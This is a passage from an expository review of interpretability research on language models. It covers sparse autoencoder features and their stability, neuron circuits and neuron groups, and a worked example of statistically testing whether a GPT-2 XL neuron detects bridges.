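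So common concepts do get features first, at least in an SAE. This doesn't show that the same is true of the network itself. The SAE's training text was very similar to Sonnet's, and the researchers couldn't separate their effects. A concept can also be represented without a feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

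These counts support the premise that concepts outnumber neurons, though less firmly than they seem to. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's size, but 12 million features is more than the 6.7 million neurons in all of Llama 3.1 405B. However, researchers choose how many features to look for, and looking for more may divide the same concepts more finely. In one of the larger SAEs for the one-layer model, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The missing boroughs are better evidence, because they show that the model can recall many specific things that even a list of millions of features leaves out.

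### Features that split and features with gaps

The SAE with about a million features has one feature for San Francisco, the next larger SAE has two, and the largest has eleven. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. The two larger SAEs also have features for some concepts, such as earthquakes, that the smallest lacks.

Splitting can reveal unexpected concepts. The smallest SAE for the one-layer model had one feature for base64, a code that turns computer files into strings of letters and digits. The next larger SAE had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. A researcher choosing concepts in advance would probably not have thought to look for this third feature.

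*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes two other changes in larger SAEs that are less welcome. In absorption, a general feature loses some of its cases to a more specific one. For example, an SAE with a feature for the name "Lily" can slightly reduce the penalty by turning its feature for women's names into one for women's names *other than Lily*. In composition, an SAE learns one feature for each coloured shape instead of separate features for colours and shapes, so that a blue square needs only one feature. The same reduction in the penalty produced the third direction in the example of dogs and violins.

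Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that these problems should disappear in SAEs that are large enough. Suppose a network represents "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for one feature will learn one that fires for any pet. With room for two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature will fire for all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" as separate features, including the one that fires for any pet.

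They found cases of this in SAEs trained on an embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature fired for words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as", on 88 to 100 percent of the examples in each group. With 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent still fired for the "ah" words but for only 24 to 39 percent of the examples in the other groups. With 131,072 features, a feature again fired for at least 93 percent of each group.

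The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features per input as the largest. Splitting may therefore come more from forcing an SAE to use too few features per input than from how many features it has in total. Their theory implies that Anthropic's SAEs use too few features per input and that some of the San Francisco features in those SAEs are mixtures.

### What the features leave out

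An SAE never copies a model's activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's activations with the SAE's copy, this preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Their largest SAE preserved 94.5 percent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

Learned features can leave out information that matters a great deal to a model's performance. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with copies reconstructed from 16 million learned features, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Many of the features were also hard to interpret or sometimes fired on text unrelated to their usual concept.

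Longer lists reduce the error, but with diminishing returns, because the remaining error comes from increasingly rare features. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding all the features in every layer of Sonnet with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

### Different training runs, different features

If SAE features are really in the network, a second SAE should find the same ones. Early evidence for this was promising, but it came from features that Bricken and colleagues had picked for close study because they were easy to analyse. They trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting weights and an SAE on each. The features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew each had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation above 0.9.

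Results for whole SAEs are worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report that Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. Their own experiments compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of activations with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features closely matched a feature of the large-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. The SAEs reproduced the activations nearly as well as the large-data SAE long before 50 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore work about equally well with mostly different features, so reproducing the activations well is no evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

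Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend learned directions in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the chance that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to copy the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

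Groups of unstable features covered the same small region of the activation space in each run, so they were not just noise. But each run divided that region along different axes, as two people might draw different grids on the same map. This is reassuring for a common concept with a stable feature. For a rare concept, the region may be real even if the particular feature is an accident of training.

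### Is there a fixed list of features?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an SAE of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller SAEs find blurred versions of it. Peng and colleagues turn a similar idea into a theory with predictions. They assume that the activations for any input are an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, whose directions are different enough to tell apart. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs, at suitably varied strengths, the list is essentially unique. No other list can describe all the inputs with fewer than K features at a time, and with any list shorter than M, some inputs need at least 2K.

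Peng and colleagues explain the reason with an example. Someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk could describe both with one word, "sidewalktree", instead of two. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks also appear separately, having a word for each makes descriptions shorter overall.

Real SAEs have too few features to include all of the network's, and they reconstruct its activity only approximately. For this case, a second theorem guarantees that an SAE with m features will find any feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If the kth most common feature appears 1/k² times as often as the most common one, the theorem covers only on the order of √m features, or a few hundred for an SAE with 131,072. Under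 Zipf's law, the rare features' combined frequency is so high that the theorem covers almost nothing until the SAE has room for nearly all the features. In simulations, SAEs found many more features than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. In SAEs with 4,096 features, about 70 percent of the features had a match in every larger SAE, and 26 to 59 percent were shared by SAEs trained on different texts. For principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, the shared proportion was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero.

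Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which means they were at most about 45 degrees apart. Random directions are almost never that close, so chance can't explain the matches. But two directions 45 degrees apart are hardly the same feature, and about 30 percent of the directions had no lasting match even by this standard.

The philosopher Grindrod defends holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar meanings near one another. SAE features appear to count against it, because they could be a basic vocabulary from which all meanings are built. "King", for example, might be made up of "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

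Grindrod argues that an SAE's ability to rebuild activations from its features doesn't settle whether those features match concepts. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. One could rebuild words by recombining the columns, but the columns would mean nothing.

The features don't look much like basic parts of meaning either. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about "growing grim about the mouth", four features of the one-layer model are noticeably active on "growing". By far the strongest fires on forms of the word "grow". The others fire on words ending in "-ing", on words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and on verbs related to the body. The "grow" feature holds almost all of the word's meaning and is about as close as anything comes to a unit for a single word. Randomly chosen features from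 a Gemma model include ones for references to roofs, salt and air conditioning. Grindrod concludes that features are at the same level as words and belong in the same network of similarities.

This argument is good against the idea that features are the building blocks of meaning, but weaker against the idea of a fixed list, because a list can contain "dog", "pet" and "grow" without any of them being basic. Grindrod also holds that larger SAEs move further from general concepts, but Peng and colleagues have evidence against this. Their largest SAE has general features, such as food, alongside more specific ones, such as potatoes and hash browns.

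Grindrod's holism requires features to be countable, since a network of similarities must have separate points. But activation space is continuous, so there is always a third direction between any two, which suggests infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that nothing meaningful lies halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features are close together in Claude 3 Sonnet. This is an intuition about meaning, not a measurement, and Grindrod allows exceptions such as "tall", which has no sharp boundary.

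Grindrod and Peng disagree about what features are, but both their accounts require features to be countable, as does the claim that concepts outnumber neurons. If researchers could divide a network's activations equally well into a thousand features or a million, whether there were too few neurons would depend on how finely they chose to divide them. The best evidence for a fixed list of features comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues have yet to test their predictions inside a language model that generates text.

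## What can researchers still learn from neurons?

Researchers can find out how a model performs a task even if some concepts have no neuron of their own. They need to know which neurons the task depends on, and there may be few of these even in a large model.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a network's units, and their connections, that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should assign a higher probability to "has" than to "have".

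They measured the behaviour as m, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured m again. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. Each result becomes a fraction of the model's full performance:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with everything − m with nothing)

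completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with everything − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. Suppose m is 5 for the intact model, 1 with nothing, 4.6 with only the circuit and 1.2 without it. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Both measures are necessary because a circuit could have a faithfulness of 1 even if other neurons could do the same job equally well without it.

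Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced part of the difference to the use of the MLP layer's compressed output as the neurons, instead of the activations inside the layer. Only the activations inside have a privileged basis, and using them made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

The rest of the difference came from how researchers choose the neurons. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons individually is slow, so they estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation, or the change in its activation between two sentences, by a slope, which is how much m changes per unit of activation. This estimate can be inaccurate because the slope can change as the activation changes. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points, but it takes a lot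 of computation and is noisy in deep networks.

Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which replaces each curved function in the model with a straight line that gives the right output for the current input. For example, Llama's activation function turns an input of 2 into 1.76. The curve's slope at that point is 1.09, which would credit the input with 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the actual output. RelP uses a slope of 0.88 instead, which gives 1.76. Where the model multiplies two numbers, each gets half the credit. The researchers used the straight lines only to choose the neurons, and they tested the circuit on the original model.

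With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, or about 0.04 percent of the model's neurons, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as SAE features. The result covers four simple sentence patterns, and the model's attention steps kept working throughout. A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections. When the researchers started with 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80 percent.

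### From Dallas to Austin

They then traced a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas, and then that its capital is Austin. An earlier study had found units for these steps in another model by training a replacement for its MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for such units among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions.

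On the Dallas question, 257 neurons met the cutoff for estimated effect. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful machine-written descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some of these neurons fit their labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one of the three "say Austin" neurons is about words ending in "un".

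The researchers tested the groups by steering the model, which means multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number and seeing how the answer changes. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggest. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

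Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of only one particular neuron in the "say a capital" group usually switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the model finds the state and its capital in separate steps.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 on the Dallas question remain unexplained. They also chose a multiplier for each group. The case therefore shows that some neurons in the circuit have understandable roles, but not what share of them do. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

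### Few neurons per task, several meanings per neuron

These results are compatible with the evidence that most neurons are polysemantic, because a circuit describes what neurons do on one kind of input. Suppose a neuron has ten unrelated meanings, one of them Texas, and each applies to one passage in 1,000. On questions about Texas, the Texas meaning always applies, while the other nine together apply less than 1 percent of the time. The neuron therefore behaves like a Texas neuron on this task, even though nine tenths of its firing in ordinary text is unrelated to Texas.

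Real neurons seem to work somewhat like this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output on particular occasions. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

A neuron with unrelated inputs can also have a consistent output. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone.

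In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers have misread most neurons that appear polysemantic. Cammarata helped write the 2020 study that described the cat-and-car neuron, and now thinks that neuron detects V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. On this view, neurons come to detect additional, related things during training. For example, a language model's neuron for "iy" might start to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

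The essay is also relevant to the counting argument. When Cammarata's team first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata reports that after later improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them are interpretable. If so, a shortage of neurons did not make that layer hard to interpret.

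The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, whereas Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 percent in 2023. The standards differ, though, and the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against comparing the 1.7 and 90 percent figures directly.

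IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee they fully understand a neuron, because it might do something quite different in combination with others.

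The dispute is partly about what counts as a single meaning. A neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning if a shared history is enough, and two if its inputs must have something in common. Either answer is of little help to someone looking for a neuron specific to one concept. If unit 55 detects V shapes, it has a single meaning, but it can't be used to find cats because it also fires on cars.

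In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) separate a neuron's meanings by sorting its activity into modes, according to the computation the neuron is taking part in. One of their neurons mainly represents Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Listing both modes is more useful than deciding whether the neuron is monosemantic.

### Sets of neurons for one concept

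A set of neurons might represent a concept even if one neuron rarely does so alone. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) collected 400 machine-written sentences about a concept such as "cat" and 1,000 about other concepts. They scored every unit in Pythia models by how well its activation alone separates the two groups. The score, average precision, is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.29 for a useless one, since 400 is 29 percent of 1,400. They called units above a threshold, usually 0.5, the concept's "experts".

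In a pilot study on GPT-2, the sets were fairly stable. When the researchers drew new sentences for the same concept, about 80 percent of the units in either set were in both. Similar concepts also had similar sets. In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the overlap between two words' sets correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how similar the words are, across 1,000 pairs. People's ratings correlate with one another at 0.84.

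The sets also reflect categories. Of the experts that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" have in common, 42 percent are also experts for "animal". When the researchers paired "animal" with four related words from another category, such as items of clothing, the average was 8 percent.

So a unit in the "dog" set often belongs to the "cat" and "animal" sets too, and the combination of units is what distinguishes dogs. But Fedzechkina and colleagues did not change the units' activations, so their results show which units track a concept but not which ones the model uses.

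In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) took 10 million passages and listed, for each one, the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the most influence on the next word. They grouped neurons that appeared on the same lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then tested the groups on another 10 million passages.

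One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". The researchers tested the group on 8,000 random passages that ended in "an".

| Change to the model | Average change in the probability of the original top word |
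|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 42 points |
| Remove almost all neurons in the six layers | 38 points |
| Keep the six and remove almost all the others | 8 points |

In the last two rows, the model also kept four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all passages. The six layers have 86,016 neurons in all, and removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most predictions.

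Removing any one of the six neurons also had almost no effect, because the other five compensated. Yet one of the six could restore most of the behaviour by itself when the others were gone, so a researcher who removed only that neuron would wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Other groups have no such backup, and in one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

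Using groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of passages, compared with 3 percent for randomly shuffled groups. Most groups deal with wording rather than things in the world. In an automated classification, 42 percent deal with common phrases and only 9 percent with topics such as football. The researchers speculate that networks dedicate neurons to computations that are needed often and must be exact, which would fit the idea that common concepts get neurons first. But their method also finds common behaviours more easily.

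Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, question whether such sets describe how a model performs a whole task. They tested five models on six tasks, from addition to school science questions, and identified the 10 percent of neurons with the most influence on each of 1,000 examples per task. Neurons that appeared in the sets for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's set.

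Ablating a task's recurring neurons reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' recurring neurons did. But on one task, which involves working out whose name comes next in a sentence, ablating its neurons left accuracy unchanged. SAE features in one of the models behaved much as neurons did, so switching from neurons to SAE features didn't solve the problem.

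The results conflict less with those of Arora and colleagues than they appear to. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is at least 23,000, and 4 percent of that is still about 900, several times the size of the circuit for verb agreement. That circuit also came from sentences built on fixed patterns, where the same neurons are more likely to recur. More seriously, two methods of estimating influence gave quite different sets of neurons for the same task, and only 16 percent of the neurons in at least one set appeared in both. Neurons identified by these methods are therefore only candidates until someone tests their importance by ablating them.

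### Choosing where to start

The counting argument is a reason for caution about searches that start from a concept. To find out what a network computes, or why it gave a particular answer, researchers do better to start from neurons, because they can list the most influential ones and then study what each does. The drawback is that they may never find a concept they care about.

For someone who needs to detect a particular concept, such as instructions for making a weapon, looking for its neuron is a poor first step unless the concept is very common. With enough labelled examples, a probe on all of a layer's neurons is better, because it can find the concept even if no single neuron stands for it. Limiting the probe to fewer and fewer neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did, shows how concentrated the information is. But a probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not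 use it.

Sets of neurons are useful for studying causes, because researchers can ablate or steer the neurons directly. They are also useful when there are no labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen from their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did.

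An SAE makes the most sense when researchers don't know which concepts to look for, or when they want to study the residual stream, which has no neurons. But they have to train it first, and it may have no feature for the concept in question. The results on verb agreement suggest trying neurons first when tracing a circuit through the MLP layers.

Failing to find a single neuron for a concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a direction for Arabic script but no neuron for it. The counting argument also predicts failure for rare concepts. If the chance of finding a neuron was 3 percent to begin with, failing to find one should hardly change anyone's beliefs. Failing to find a neuron for "dog" is more informative, because it suggests that even common concepts share neurons in that network.

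Failing to find a group of neurons is not conclusive either. Shilov and colleagues note that their method can miss a group because the text has too few relevant passages, the estimates of influence are wrong, or the grouping step separates neurons that work together. A failed probe on a whole layer, despite plenty of examples, is stronger evidence that the information is absent, but only from that layer and only in a form that a weighted sum can read.

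### Testing a supposed "bridge" neuron

A successful search needs checking too. In an invented example, a researcher collects 40 passages, 20 of which mention bridges, and searches all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL for the one that best separates the two groups. The best neuron classifies 38 of the 40 passages correctly, where correct means firing on passages that mention bridges and not firing on the others.

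With so many candidates, some neurons will do well by luck. A neuron that fires at random on half of all passages has about a 4 in a million chance of being right on at least 34 of the 40. If all 307,200 neurons were like that, we would expect about one of them to do this well, so finding one neuron that scores 85 percent would not be evidence of anything more than luck.

By contrast, a neuron firing at random has only about a 7.5 in 10 billion chance of getting at least 38 right. Multiplying by the 307,200 candidates gives about 0.0002, so luck would produce such a winner in roughly one search in 4,400. If the researcher also tried 20 firing thresholds for each neuron, there were 20 times as many candidates, and the probability rises to about 0.005. Real neurons don't fire like coin tosses, so a useful check is to shuffle the labels "bridge" and "no bridge", repeat the whole search many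 times and see how high the winning scores are.

The simplest correction is to test the winning neuron on new passages. Suppose it gets 35 of 40 right, a little worse than before. Some drop is expected because the neuron was chosen for its best result. But this time only one neuron is being tested, and a random neuron would do as well about once in 1.4 million tries.

So the neuron responds to something connected with bridges, but that could be bridges themselves, rivers, roads or the word "bridge". The researcher therefore tries passages that contain some of these things without the others.

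| Passages about | Share on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|
| Bridges over water | 90% |
| Ferries, and tunnels under rivers | 75% |
| Bridges over roads or railways | 20% |
| Rivers with no crossing | 5% |
| The card game, dental bridges, "bridging the gap" | 4% |

The neuron seems to detect ways of crossing water. Most of the bridges in the first 40 passages happened to cross rivers, so those passages could not show whether the neuron detects bridges or ways of crossing water in general. The researcher has to test the new description on fresh passages, because the passages already examined suggested it.

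The next step is to look at every level of activation in ordinary text. Of a million passages, 2,000 are about crossing water, and the neuron fires on 20,000.

| Activation, compared with the neuron's maximum | Passages | Share about crossing water |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 400 | 95% |
| 20–60% | 1,600 | 50% |
| Below 20% | 18,000 | 3% |

The neuron fires on 1,720 of the 2,000 relevant passages, a sensitivity of 86 percent, but these are only 8.6 percent of its firings. Counting only activations above 60 percent raises specificity to 95 percent but cuts sensitivity to 19 percent. No threshold gives both high sensitivity and high specificity. The researcher should also read a sample of the weak activations, in case they share a second meaning.

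Finally, the researcher tests whether the model uses the neuron. After "They crossed the river by the old stone", the model gives "bridge" a probability of 60 percent. Setting the neuron to its average activation lowers this to 59 percent, a drop no larger than ablating other neurons in the same layer causes. As the six neurons for "an" show, this small effect could mean that the neuron does nothing or that other neurons make up for it.

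So the researcher uses RelP to find seven more neurons that influence the prediction, and ablates all eight on new sentences of the same kind. The average probability of "bridge" falls from 60 to 15 percent. Ablating eight random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 59 percent, and ablating the chosen eight barely affects predictions on unrelated text. To check that the original neuron contributes, the researcher ablates only the other seven, which leaves the probability at 35 percent. Restoring the original neuron therefore recovers 20 of the 45 percentage points lost.

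The tests support the claim that when this neuron fires strongly, the text is almost always about crossing water, and that the neuron is one of at least eight that help the model predict the word "bridge". This is narrower than what the researcher set out to show, which was that this was a neuron for "bridge".
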